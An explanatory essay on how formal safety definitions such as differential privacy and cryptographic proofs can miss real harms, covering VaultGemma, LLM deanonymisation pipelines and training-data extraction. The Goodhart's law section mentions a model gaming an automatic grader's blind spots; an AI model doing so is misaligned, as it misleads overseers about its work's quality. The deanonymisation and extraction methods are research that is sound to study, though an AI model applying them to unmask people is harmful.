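# Formal safety definitions and the harms they were meant to prevent

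## What is a formal safety definition, and how can it miss the harm?

A formal safety definition is a mathematically exact statement of what it means for a system to be safe in some respect. Researchers write these definitions because harms such as a leaked medical record, a hijacked account or a crash are hard to reason about directly, whereas a precise property can appear in a theorem. The property then stands in for the absence of the harm. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect an algorithm's output, stands in for privacy. A classifier whose answer stays the same under every small change to an image's pixels stands in for a secure one, and a model that looks as if it had never seen some deleted data stands in for one that has forgotten it. Such a property is called a *surrogate*. A theorem that a system has the property, under stated assumptions, is called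 a *guarantee*.

The practice took its modern form in cryptography. Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, dates it to 1982, when Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined what it means for encryption to keep a message private and then proved that a particular scheme met the definition. Until then, the only reason to trust a cipher was that clever people had tried and failed to break it. By 2004, roughly half the papers at the field's top conferences followed this pattern of definition, scheme and proof.

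Machine learning has since borrowed much of this. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Engineers *train* it by running it on examples and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to bring its outputs closer to the ones they want. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text. Its *training data* are the documents that supply the examples, such as web pages, books and computer code, and they sometimes include personal details that somebody once put online.

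### From a harm to a theorem

Researchers get from a harm to a theorem in three steps, and they lose something at each.

Researchers first write down a *threat model*, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get it past software that detects copies. He may know how the software works inside, or he may only be able to feed it videos and watch what happens. He can crop the picture, add a wide border or re-film a television screen, because his viewers want to see the match and will tolerate the changes. A threat model that allowed only changes too small for a person to notice would exclude this attacker.

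At the first step, the definition loses every attacker and every harm that the threat model omits. This loss can be large when one word, such as "privacy", covers many harms. In *What's Privacy Good for?*, Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025) surveyed 400 students about 14 harms that might follow when AI systems infer personal data, including manipulation, discrimination and harassment. They point out that a hiring system trained with differential privacy could protect the people in its training data and still infer secrets about the job candidates it assesses.

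The second step turns the threat model into a definition, which has to fix what counts as a successful attack. This is harder than it sounds. Katz and Lindell, in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, report the answers students give when asked to define secure encryption, often in the same order:

- *Nobody can find the key.* A scheme that ignores the key and prints the message in the clear passes this test.
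- *Nobody can find the whole message.* A scheme that reveals 90% of an employment contract passes, even if the salary is in that 90%.
- *Nobody can find any character of the message.* A scheme could still reveal whether the salary is above $100,000.
- *Nobody can learn anything meaningful.* This is close, but "meaningful" has no definition and varies from one use to the next.

Cryptographers settled on defining encryption as secure if no attacker can compute any function of the message from its encrypted form. In Katz and Lindell's view, a student who objects that they never meant to allow a scheme that prints the message has conceded that their own definition failed to say what they meant.

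Cryptographers usually state such definitions as an *adversary game*, a formal contest whose winning condition defines a successful attack. Rogaway's simplest example concerns random-looking bits. A generator G takes a random seed of n bits and stretches it into a longer string of N bits. The adversary D is an algorithm that can ask for strings. In game 1 it receives outputs of G on fresh random seeds, and in game 0 it receives N truly random bits each time. It then outputs 1 or 0 as its guess about which game it is in, and its score, the *advantage*, is

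Adv(D) = Pr[D outputs 1 in game 1] − Pr[D outputs 1 in game 0].

A generator that turns every 100-bit seed into 200 zeros is useless. Suppose an adversary asks for one string and outputs 1 exactly when the string is all zeros. It outputs 1 with probability 1 in game 1 and with probability 2^−200 in game 0. Its advantage is therefore 1 − 2^−200, almost the maximum, so the generator correctly fails the definition.

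An adversary with unlimited time can beat every generator by trying all 2^n seeds and checking whether the string it was given is one of the possible outputs. Its advantage is at least 1 − 2^(n−N), which is never less than one half. A usable definition therefore has to limit the adversary's computing power. That limit comes from the threat model, and an error in it will not show up in the mathematics.

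This second step leaves out anything the game has no move for. Rogaway writes that definitions always embed a model, and the standard model of computation leaves out that real computers take time, use power and leak radiation. Attackers have exploited this omission. Katz and Lindell describe smart cards whose encryption schemes had security proofs. Attackers worked out the key by measuring how each card's power use rose and fell as it encrypted. In a later essay, *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, Rogaway (2012) insists that people invent definitions rather than discover them, which means they can also invent an unsuitable one.

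The last step produces a theorem or a score. A typical theorem has the form "given that assumption X is true, construction Y is secure according to the definition". X may be false, and Y is a construction on paper, which may differ from the code on a device. As Katz and Lindell stress, a security definition limits an adversary's powers but assumes nothing about its strategy, so a theorem also covers attacks within those limits that nobody has thought of yet. Where nobody can prove a theorem, researchers run known attacks and report how often the system withstands them. This score gives much less assurance, because it covers only the attacks they ran.

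### Sufficient, necessary, both or neither

If all three steps have gone as well as they can and a system provably has the surrogate property, what we can conclude about the harm depends on the logical relation between the two. A surrogate can be *sufficient*, *necessary*, both, or neither. It is sufficient if the harm cannot happen whenever the surrogate holds, and necessary if its failure would let the harm happen even with every other route to the harm closed.

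For example, if the harm is that a burglar gets in, the surrogate might be that the front-door lock resists picking.

| Building and burglars | Is a pick-proof lock enough? | Is it needed? | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windowless steel store; picking the lock is the only way in | Yes | Yes | Both |
| The same store, with a second door behind the first that no burglar can open | Yes | No | Sufficient only |
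| House with windows; burglars pick locks and also break glass | No | Yes | Necessary only |
| House with windows; burglars cannot pick locks and always break glass | No | No | Neither |

The lock and its test certificate are the same in every row, and only the building and the burglars change. So nobody can tell how a surrogate relates to the harm by studying the surrogate alone. A relation that held when researchers wrote the definition can also stop holding when attackers learn something new.

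The students' definitions of encryption can be classified the same way. Hiding the key is necessary, since anyone who has it can decrypt, but far from sufficient. Hiding every function of the message is sufficient for secrecy against the attackers in the model, but it is more than some users need, because an encryption scheme that leaked one harmless fact about the message would fail this definition.

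These relations are all-or-nothing, so they don't measure how much harm meeting a definition would prevent. Suppose that in a certain town, burglars enter through a window in nineteen burglaries out of twenty and pick a lock in the other. A pick-proof lock is necessary for a secure house, but fitting one everywhere would prevent at most a twentieth of the burglaries, and fewer if the lock-pickers started breaking windows instead.

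### A false proof, a false assumption, and a true theorem about the wrong property

A security proof is meant to show that if an assumption A holds, the system has a property S, which people hope will prevent the harm. When the system does harm anyway, people tend to say that the proof "failed", which can mean any of three things. The proof may be wrong, the proof may be correct but A false, or A and S may both hold and the harm still happen.

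False proofs are more common than an outsider might expect. In *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, Lyu, Su and Li (2016) examined a method that answers a long series of questions about a private database with only "above the threshold" or "below" each time. The method is attractive because "below" answers use up none of the privacy allowance. Of the six versions they compared, including their own, four did not deliver the privacy that their designers had claimed. Three of those four do not meet the definition at any finite level. The fourth meets it only with a bound weaker by a factor of (1 + 6c)/4, where c is the number of "above" answers allowed. Its designers had in mind an application with c between 50 and 400, which makes the bound roughly 75 to 600 times weaker than claimed. Lyu and colleagues trace two of the errors to combining two arguments that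 cannot be used together. One bounds the privacy loss when every answer is "below", and its mirror image does the same when every answer is "above", but they cannot both be applied to a run with mixed answers. Lyu and colleagues add that the first paper to report errors in these methods also contained a wrong proof.

Standardisation does not reliably catch such errors either. OCB2, an encryption method whose designers meant it to be provably secure, became part of an international standard in 2009. About 15 years after it was proposed, Inoue, Iwata and colleagues broke it with practical attacks in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (2019). One of its building blocks is secure only under certain technical restrictions, which OCB2 did not always meet.

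A safety guarantee can fail when its proof is valid but one of its assumptions is false in practice. Differential privacy commonly relies on adding random noise from a smooth mathematical distribution, but computers store rounded numbers. *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) showed that this rounding leaves gaps in the possible noise values, which an attacker can use to break the guarantee with a few queries. All four general-purpose systems then publicly available were vulnerable.

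A false assumption does not always make the harm more likely, though. Two US cryptographic standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on the difficulty of problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm that solves large enough instances of some of these problems far faster than cryptographers had believed possible. But at the sizes the standards use, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which were already far out of reach, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem takes exponential time to solve, is an even more extreme case. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a refutation, together with a version for the proof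 checker Lean. Refuting the conjecture leaves every result that assumed it with a false premise. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer's memory could hold a larger input.

A true theorem about the wrong property is harder to catch, because checking the proof and testing the assumptions won't reveal the problem. The best-known case is the Wi-Fi standard WPA2. A device and an access point use a four-message handshake to agree on a secret key. The device then encrypts its traffic with that key and a packet counter, and must never use the same counter value twice with the same key. In 2005 He, Sundararajan, Datta, Derek and Mitchell proved that the handshake yields a secret key even if an attacker tampers with the messages. Other proofs showed that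 the encryption is secure as long as no counter value repeats under the same key.

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found an attack that exploits how the handshake and the encryption connect. The attacker blocks the device's reply to the third handshake message, so the access point resends the message. The device then installs the same key a second time, which resets the counter to zero. It encrypts new traffic with combinations of key and counter that it has already used, and the attacker can begin to decrypt that traffic. The attacker never learns the key. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that the 2005 proof seems correct. People had studied the handshake and the encryption separately, he wrote, but apparently nobody had looked closely at the two together.

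This case does not fit neatly into one category. The encryption proofs assumed that a counter never repeats, and the attack made that assumption false. But the handshake theorem remained true during the attack. It established only that the key was secret, and Wi-Fi users needed more than that, because the formal model did not represent when a device installs the key. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* later supplied a model of the handshake, the encryption, and their interaction, which was the first detailed enough to detect the attack.

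The smart cards are also a case of a definition missing the harm, rather than of a false assumption. The scheme on the card remained secure against attackers who see encrypted messages, which is all the theorem covered, but the definition did not include attackers who measure the card's power use.

### Goodhart's law, and a field that optimises a definition

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. Gilmer and colleagues briefly mention it as the broader phenomenon that includes attacks on classifiers. It applies most directly to a system that games its metric. For example, a model trained to earn high marks from an automatic grader may learn to exploit the grader's blind spots, so that its marks go up while its work gets no better. The pressure to score well causes this gap between the score and the quality of the work.

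A research field that optimises a definition is different, because it can miss the harm without anyone exploiting a loophole. Imagine that a town's lockmakers award a yearly prize for the lock that resists picking the longest. After ten years, the best locks hold out for an hour instead of a minute and nobody has cheated on the tests, but burglars still come in through the windows. Resistance to picking was never a good measure of burglary in that town, so the prize did not spoil one. This is *drift*, in which work keeps improving a surrogate while its link to the harm is broken, or while nobody has ever shown that there was a link.

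The two problems call for different remedies. A grader with blind spots needs to be replaced with one that is harder to fool. A stricter picking test would not help the town, and might do some damage if it drew more lockmakers away from thinking about glass. Gilmer and colleagues made a complaint of the second kind in 2018 about research on defending image classifiers. They wrote that papers in that field had mostly studied "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern".

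## Which privacy harms does a record-level guarantee cover?

Differential privacy (DP) is a property of algorithms that take in a dataset and produce a partly random output, such as a table of statistics or a trained language model. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith defined it in 2006. Roughly, any output must be about as likely with a given record in the dataset as without it, so nobody can learn much about that record by studying the output. But people want to protect secrets, and a secret may appear in one record, in ten, or in none.

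### The definition

Two datasets are *neighbours* if they differ in a single record. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here M(D) is the algorithm's output on dataset D, and S can be any event an outsider might observe, such as a model completing someone's name with their home address. The inequality must hold for every S, including harmful ones. It must also hold when D and D′ are swapped.

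The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), limits how much one record can change the probability of any event. The probability can change by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 7.4 at ε = 2. Suppose ε is 2, and leave δ aside. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that a certain record was in the training data can justifiably become at most 88% sure by studying the model, and one who starts at 1% can reach at most 7%. These limits hold regardless of what else the attacker knows or how much computing power they have.

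The number δ (delta) is a small extra allowance that can let an algorithm expose someone's data completely. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an algorithm that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's data in full. This algorithm can satisfy the definition as long as δ is above 1/n, so a sensible δ is far smaller than 1/n. The draft also reports a consensus that ε values up to 1 protect people well in most cases. Many deployed systems use values between 1 and 20, and experiments have shown that the higher ones do not always give meaningful protection.

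Privacy budgets add up across uses of the same data, so ten analyses at ε = 0.1 each have a combined ε of at most 1. Processing an output further can't weaken the guarantee unless it involves going back to the data, so a model that satisfies DP still satisfies it however people query it.

### Training a model under DP

In ordinary training, a computer works out a *gradient* for each example, which is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's adjustable numbers, showing how to change them to do better on that example. It averages the gradients over a batch of examples and adjusts the model accordingly. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and pull the model strongly towards itself. The standard private method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, limits that pull and then hides what remains of it:

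1. Draw a batch at random, giving every record the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Compute each record's gradient g separately. If its length ‖g‖ exceeds a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C by multiplying it by C/‖g‖. This is *clipping*.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise to every number in the total. The noise comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σC.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the model.

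After clipping, adding or removing one record can change the total by at most C. The noise is on a similar scale, so an observer cannot reliably tell whether the record was included. The random draw also helps, because most steps do not use any given record. An accounting program adds up the privacy loss over all the steps and calculates a final ε and δ. Raising σ lowers ε but makes the model worse. Engineers partly compensate by using very large batches, since step 4 divides the noise by the batch size.

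### Inferences that DP permits

The definition compares a world with a person's record to a world without it, so it limits only harms that depend on the record. Dwork and Aaron Roth's textbook on DP gives the example of a medical study showing that smoking causes cancer. An insurer reads the study and raises a smoker's premium. The study has cost him money, but DP does not prevent this harm because the study would have reached the same conclusion without his record.

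Near and Darais make the same point with an invented finding that most people named Joe enjoy pumpkin spice lattes. Anyone can then guess what a particular Joe likes, even if that Joe lives off-grid and has never bought a coffee. An older goal, from the statistician Tore Dalenius, was that published statistics should not improve anyone's guesses about an individual. Later work showed that this is generally impossible if the statistics are to be informative at all. DP's designers therefore deliberately chose not to cover such inferences, which was reasonable because a definition that forbade them would forbid medical research.

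### Ten copies of a phone number

The definition leaves open what a "single record" is. In NIST's glossary, this choice is the *unit of privacy*, meaning the definition chosen for neighbouring datasets. Under NIST's *event-level privacy*, neighbours differ in one event, such as a transaction, while under user-level privacy they differ in everything one person contributed. Near and Darais consider the unit more important than ε in many ways. With taxi data, for example, event-level privacy protects a single trip, but an attacker may still learn where a regular passenger lives from their nightly trips home.

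They also suggest a practical test, which is to write down the two hypotheses the attacker wants to tell apart and check whether the matching datasets are neighbours. Suppose a coffee stand sold 632 lattes in October, and an attacker wants to know whether one customer bought fewer than 30 of them or more than 200. The matching datasets differ by at least 170 transactions. Event-level privacy directly protects only against someone trying to detect a single purchase, while user-level privacy also protects against this attacker.

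Datasets that differ in several records get a weaker guarantee, which NIST's *group privacy* entry describes as depending on the size of the group. Suppose a phone number occurs in ten records, with ε = 2 and δ = 0. Removing one record can change the probability of an event by a factor of at most e^2, so removing all ten, one after another, can change it by a factor of at most e^20, or about 485 million.

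Suppose an attacker who knows the area code of a phone number asks a model for the remaining seven digits. A model that had never seen the number would guess it about once in ten million tries. If the number appears in a single record, DP caps the probability of a correct answer at 7.4 in ten million, which is excellent protection. If it appears in ten records, the cap is 485 million divided by ten million, or about 48, which rules out nothing because no probability exceeds 1.

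The model still might not reveal the number, because the bound describes the worst case and real leakage is usually smaller. But the evidence that the number is safe would then have to come from testing, and people adopt DP largely to avoid relying on tests.

### VaultGemma

When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, the language model, which has a billion parameters, was the largest openly available model trained with DP from the start. Its training data, described in the technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), were 13 trillion *tokens* (words or fragments of words) from web pages, code and scientific articles. The team packed them into sequences of 1,024 tokens and ran 100,000 steps of DP-SGD with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. The trained model has a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10, and the unit of privacy is one sequence.

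VaultGemma's δ is slightly larger than one divided by the number of training sequences, since 13 trillion tokens make roughly 12.7 billion sequences. By itself, the stated guarantee would therefore permit an algorithm that published one random sequence in full. VaultGemma's training does not do this, and because it uses bell-curve noise, protection tends to weaken gradually instead of vanishing all at once. We know this from how the algorithm works and could not infer it from the published ε and δ alone.

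A larger problem is that the guarantee covers sequences rather than documents or people. The team split long documents over several sequences and packed short ones together. They also sampled documents from some sources more than once, up to seven times, and the guarantee treats the copies as separate units. If somebody posted a secret once and the team used that document seven times, the group bound is e^14, or about 1.2 million. Most sources contributed each document at most twice, which lowers the bound to e^4, or about 55.

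The allowance δ also grows with the size of the group. For k records, the general formula gives δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). With ten records, VaultGemma's δ rises from about one in nine billion to 0.8%. With thirteen, it exceeds 1, and the inequality then holds for every algorithm, including one that publishes all its data. An analysis tailored to DP-SGD might give a tighter bound for groups, but the published guarantee covers single sequences.

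*VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of the model, explains that the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply the fact if many sequences contain information relevant to it. It adds that user-level privacy would be the better choice where data clearly belong to particular users.

Other descriptions of the model are looser. The technical report's introduction presents DP training as a way to learn without being "overly influenced by any single document or user's data", which is more than a sequence-level guarantee provides. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* page advertises efficient training of custom models that are "private by design", but the guarantee covers only the data Google trained on. If a hospital trains VaultGemma further on its own patient notes by ordinary methods, the guarantee does not protect those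 notes.

The team also tested for memorisation. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50, exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. They detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, and some in every Gemma model trained without DP. This is good evidence that the noise works on ordinary training text. But the test only detects near-copies, so it would miss a private fact that the model had learned from many sequences and stated in different words.

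The protection lowers the model's performance. The table shows percentage scores for VaultGemma, Gemma 3 1B (a Google model of similar size trained without DP) and GPT-2 (released by OpenAI in 2019). The first three rows come from the technical report. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which compares the models by FactScore, a measure of how many of the individual claims in a generated text are correct.

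| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, no DP | GPT-2 1.5B, no DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Correct claims, AI topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Correct claims, science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

The VaultGemma team describe the performance gap as about five years of progress. Some of the gap is due to VaultGemma's older Gemma 2 design and training recipe rather than differential privacy. Still, the large loss on trivia is expected, because training that prevents a model from learning a secret from one sequence also prevents it from learning an obscure fact from one sequence.

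### Secrets that belong to several people

VaultGemma's designers could have chosen a larger unit, but *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee et al., 2022) argues that no unit would be right for ordinary language, because secrets in text do not have clear boundaries.

In the main example from Brown and colleagues' paper, Alice messages Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob replies by asking who will have custody of the children, and later mentions the divorce to Charlie. User-level DP limits the effect of deleting all of Alice's messages, but Bob's messages would still reveal the divorce. Treating each conversation as a unit would cover the exchange between Alice and Bob but not the one between Bob and Charlie. Brown and colleagues also found a real case in the emails of the energy company Enron, where an employee had sent his wife's social security number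 to a colleague and the wife had no record of her own to withhold.

Group privacy is poorly suited to secrets that many people share, because its guarantee weakens as more people share them. Widely shared information can still be sensitive. For example, more than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies, for about a year before publication. Their emails would have contained the same secret hundreds of times, and exposing it early could have endangered the investigation and its sources.

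Brown and colleagues propose a different standard, based on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*. Under this theory, a flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. Five features describe the flow: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. Changing any one can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. A crisis counsellor may tell the emergency services what a caller in danger said, but may not tell the caller's employer. A programmer who puts a phone number on a code-sharing site expects other programmers to use it, and may object if a chatbot gives it to strangers.

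The DP inequality has no term for any of these features. This is a weakness, but it also lets a computer enforce DP without understanding the text. Brown and colleagues describe an ideal of "secret-level" DP, in which adding or removing any one secret would make little difference to the model. To achieve it, someone would first have to find every passage that reveals the secret, a task that DP otherwise lets its users avoid. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models on text that its writers explicitly meant for the public.

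Brown and colleagues show convincingly that DP is not sufficient for privacy in text. They give less evidence of how often this insufficiency matters, because they reason from examples and do not measure how much of the private information in a real collection of text is spread over several people's records. They accept that DP suits some data well, such as a medical survey with one row per patient, or a person's search history, since other people rarely write about what someone searched for. They also agree that training a model with DP is better for the individual than training it without DP.

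### What the defenders of DP can reply

A defender can argue that DP limits what changes when a person contributes data and was never meant to keep Alice's divorce secret. Near and Darais state that DP does not prevent people from making inferences about you. On this view, the fault lies with whoever calls a model "private" without stating the unit of privacy.

Official guidance is similar. NIST published the final version of its guidelines (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025, after revising the draft to make its wording more precise. The guidelines are meant to help buyers judge claims like the example in NIST's release, in which a vendor guarantees that nobody can re-identify a person in a database if the owner uses the vendor's software. The 2023 draft recommended user-level privacy as the safest default, but warned that a meaningful unit can be difficult or impossible to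 define for text, pictures and video. For example, if one person's email describes someone else, it is unclear whose privacy its release would violate.

The defenders' more practical answer is to use user-level units, which solve part of the problem. If one person wrote all ten records containing the phone number, a user-level guarantee at ε = 2 reduces the factor from 485 million to 7.4. One way to provide this guarantee is to cap the number of records each person may contribute and add enough noise to hide that many at once. This method requires data labelled by author, such as messages in an app, and much text from the web has no such labels. It also reduces accuracy, because a higher cap requires more noise at the same ε. If ten different people wrote down the number, a user-level guarantee is no better than a record-level one.

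So the reply successfully defends the theorem, but whoever deploys the system still has to match the theorem to a harm. O'Reilly's *Eyes on the Privacy Unit*, a chapter in a textbook for practitioners, warns that privacy units in real deployments may not correspond to individuals, and says practitioners are responsible for choosing a meaningful unit.

### Harms that need no training record

All the cases so far concern information in the training data, but a model can also reveal information about people who are absent from that data. If the training data contain nothing by or about a woman named Maria, she has no record to remove, so for her the DP inequality holds with ε = 0 and δ = 0, the strongest guarantee possible. Somebody can still paste her forum posts into the model and ask where she lives. If the posts mention the tram she takes, a flooded underpass and a local election, the model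 may well infer her location.

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, sort the ways that language models expose personal data into five types. Only one is the model repeating its training data. Providers can also expose chat logs, through a breach or a policy that users did not understand, and software agents can pass on private documents that they were handling for a user. The remaining two types are inferring personal attributes from innocuous text, as with Maria, and gathering scattered public facts. To illustrate the last type, Mireshghallah and Li asked ChatGPT's research tool about a particular person's pet, and it found the cat's name in a comment hidden in the code of a web page. Websites often ask for such details when someone has forgotten a password.

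DP training could help with the first of these five harms. It does not address the leaked chat logs or the careless agents, and it limits inference and gathering only to the extent that the model relies on something it memorised about the victim.

The most detailed measurements of this kind of harm concern *deanonymisation*, which means identifying the person behind an anonymous account. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so that they could check the answers without exposing anyone who was hiding. A language model removed names, handles and links from a summary of each user's posts, and an agent with web search then tried to identify the person. It correctly named 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it offered were right. Each attempt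 cost between $1 and $4.

Lermen and colleagues also tried the agent on people who really were anonymous. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. The agent worked on the 33 interviews in which scientists discussed their past research. It appears to have identified nine of them, got two wrong, and refused or gave up on the other 22. They checked these matches by hand but could not confirm them with certainty.

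The pipeline for attacking many people at once has four steps. A language model extracts revealing details from each person's posts. A search by similarity of meaning then finds the most promising candidates, and a stronger model compares these and picks one. Finally, the system scores its confidence so that the attacker can discard doubtful matches. In one test, the pipeline was used to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At a confidence threshold where 99% of its guesses were right, it found 45.1% of the accounts. An older method, adapted from an attack on anonymised Netflix ratings, found 0.1%. The similarity search alone found 4.4%, so most of the gain came from the models' reasoning.

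In a harder test, they divided the posts of 9,781 Reddit users between the site's main film forum and several smaller ones, then tried to match the two sets using only the films people mentioned. At 99% precision, they matched 2.8% of users. At 90% precision, the rate ranged from 3.1% for users who had mentioned one film in both places to 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. This suggests that the models were mostly comparing the text they were given. Limiting what the models learned in training would not have removed the clues in that text.

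The headline rates probably overstate the danger to careful people. Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page is not trying to hide, and may have left more clues than someone who is. In the main matching tests, every target had a true match among the candidates. An attacker whose targets may be missing from the candidates will make more wrong guesses. But the attack still works well with many more candidates. At 90% precision, it found 68% of targets among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000.

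Anonymous accounts used to be fairly safe because unmasking one took hours of expert work, and few people were worth that effort. Lermen and colleagues think the models reduce the effort, but do not claim that they notice anything a skilled investigator would miss. They credit Robin Staab and colleagues with the same observation in earlier work on inferring personal attributes.

Training only on text that people meant to publish, as Brown and colleagues recommend, would not restore that safety. The attacker supplies the posts when using the model, and most of those posts were already public. For structured data such as film ratings, earlier researchers concluded that the only reliable defence was not to release the data. Lermen and colleagues think online text may need similar caution, but they acknowledge that the posts that identify people also make online communities worth joining.

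## Does a record-level guarantee stop a model from repeating its training text?

Mireshghallah and Li list five kinds of exposure, and DP training most directly addresses the one in which a model repeats its training data. Developers often take a small ε, or a failed attempt to detect which records were in the training data, as evidence that a model will not do this. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) argue in *Beyond Indistinguishability* that neither is enough. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) calculate in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* when DP is enough. The two results are compatible because whether DP is enough depends on how easily an attacker could guess the text without the model.

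### Three games

In *membership inference*, a referee draws two records from the same source, flips a coin, and adds one or the other to the training data. The attacker receives the trained model and the first record, and wins by correctly guessing whether that record was in the training data. Blind guessing wins half the time. Attackers do better by measuring the model's *loss* on the record, which is low when the model gives the text a high probability. Training lowers the loss on training text, so a simple attack is to answer "yes" whenever the loss is below a threshold. A better attack is to compare the loss with a second model's loss on the same record, to correct for text that is easy to predict anyway.

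*Counterfactual memorisation* compares models trained with a record to models trained with another record in its place. Researchers score each model on the record from 0 to 1, for instance by the probability it gives to the correct next token, and take the average difference. The attacker in this game chooses how to score the models and tries to make the difference large. This comparison can greatly lower the estimate of how much a model has memorised. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), a model reproduced 1.6% of a set of Python functions almost word for word. A reference model, standing in for one that had never seen the functions, reproduced 1.2%, and 0.5% of the functions were reproduced by the first model but not by the reference model.

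In *extraction*, the attacker knows how a text begins, say "my phone number is", and wants the rest. In Che and colleagues' version, the attacker may prompt the model as often as they like, then submits a list of at most m candidates and wins if the true ending is on it. In the usual laboratory test, which is simpler, researchers give the model the real opening of a training text and check whether it continues with the real ending. When the output is random, repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

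DP limits the attacker in all three games. The table gives the limits for ε = 2 and δ = 0, assuming the guarantee covers swapping one record for another.

| Game | How the attacker wins | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Says whether the record was in the training data | Right 88% of the time |
| Counterfactual memorisation | Finds a score that the record's presence changes a lot | Average difference of 0.76 |
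| Extraction | Lists the secret among m candidates | 7.4 times the chance of doing so without the model |

The first two limits are fixed numbers. The third multiplies a chance that DP does not control.

### Ratios and absolute probabilities

Let p₀ be the probability that a model produces a text without having trained on its record, and p₁ the probability that the trained model produces it. Liu and colleagues' central point is that differential privacy (DP) and membership inference concern how large p₁ is relative to p₀, whereas extraction concerns p₁ alone.

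Suppose an office email ends with a standard legal disclaimer that appears in thousands of other emails. A model that never saw this email would complete the disclaimer 90% of the time, and training on the email raises that to 91%. An attacker can hardly tell whether the email was in the training data, but anyone can extract the disclaimer. Suppose instead that training raises the probability of an unusual string from one in a trillion to one in a million. An attacker who can read the model's probabilities will easily detect the change, but would need about a million attempts to make the model output the string.

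Liu and colleagues' formal proof is less convincing than these examples because it doesn't exhibit a system that leaks. It compares the upper limit that DP places on telling datasets apart with the upper limit it places on reproducing a text, and shows that either can be larger. For instance, if p₀ is above one third, the limit on reproduction is larger at every ε. The disclaimer example does exhibit a leak, since a model that ignored this email entirely, with ε = 0, would still output the disclaimer.

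Repeating text with a high p₀ is harmful in some cases and not in others. A model that recites a disclaimer reveals no secret, but a publisher may well object if it recites a famous novel, however many copies were online. A phone number can have a high p₀ simply because nine other records contain it, and repeating it can still expose private information.

Liu and colleagues propose bounding extraction directly. They consider models that customers can use only by sending prompts and receiving text. Such a system is *(l, b)-inextractable* with respect to a set of protected texts if an attacker needs at least 2^b attempts on average to make it output any protected passage of at least l tokens. At b = 32, for example, an attacker needs over four billion attempts on average. The definition follows the convention in cryptography, where b bits of security means that an attack takes about 2^b operations.

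To estimate b, researchers feed the model the protected text and note the rank of each correct token among the model's predictions. If the correct token ranks fifth, four others are at least as likely, so its probability cannot exceed 1/5 however the attacker adjusts the randomness of the output. Multiplying these limits across the passage gives an upper bound on the probability that the model generates it. For example, a three-token secret with ranks 1, 2 and 5 has a probability of at most 1/10 per attempt, so b is at least log₂ 10, or about 3.3. The calculation needs one pass over the text instead of thousands of trial generations.

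The ceiling covers every setting of the output's randomness, but only for prompts made of the text that actually came before the secret. Liu and colleagues also tested specially optimised prompts and found that these barely beat the original text. That is decent evidence for ordinary models, but the definition covers any attacker, and the estimate does not establish that the ceiling holds for all of them.

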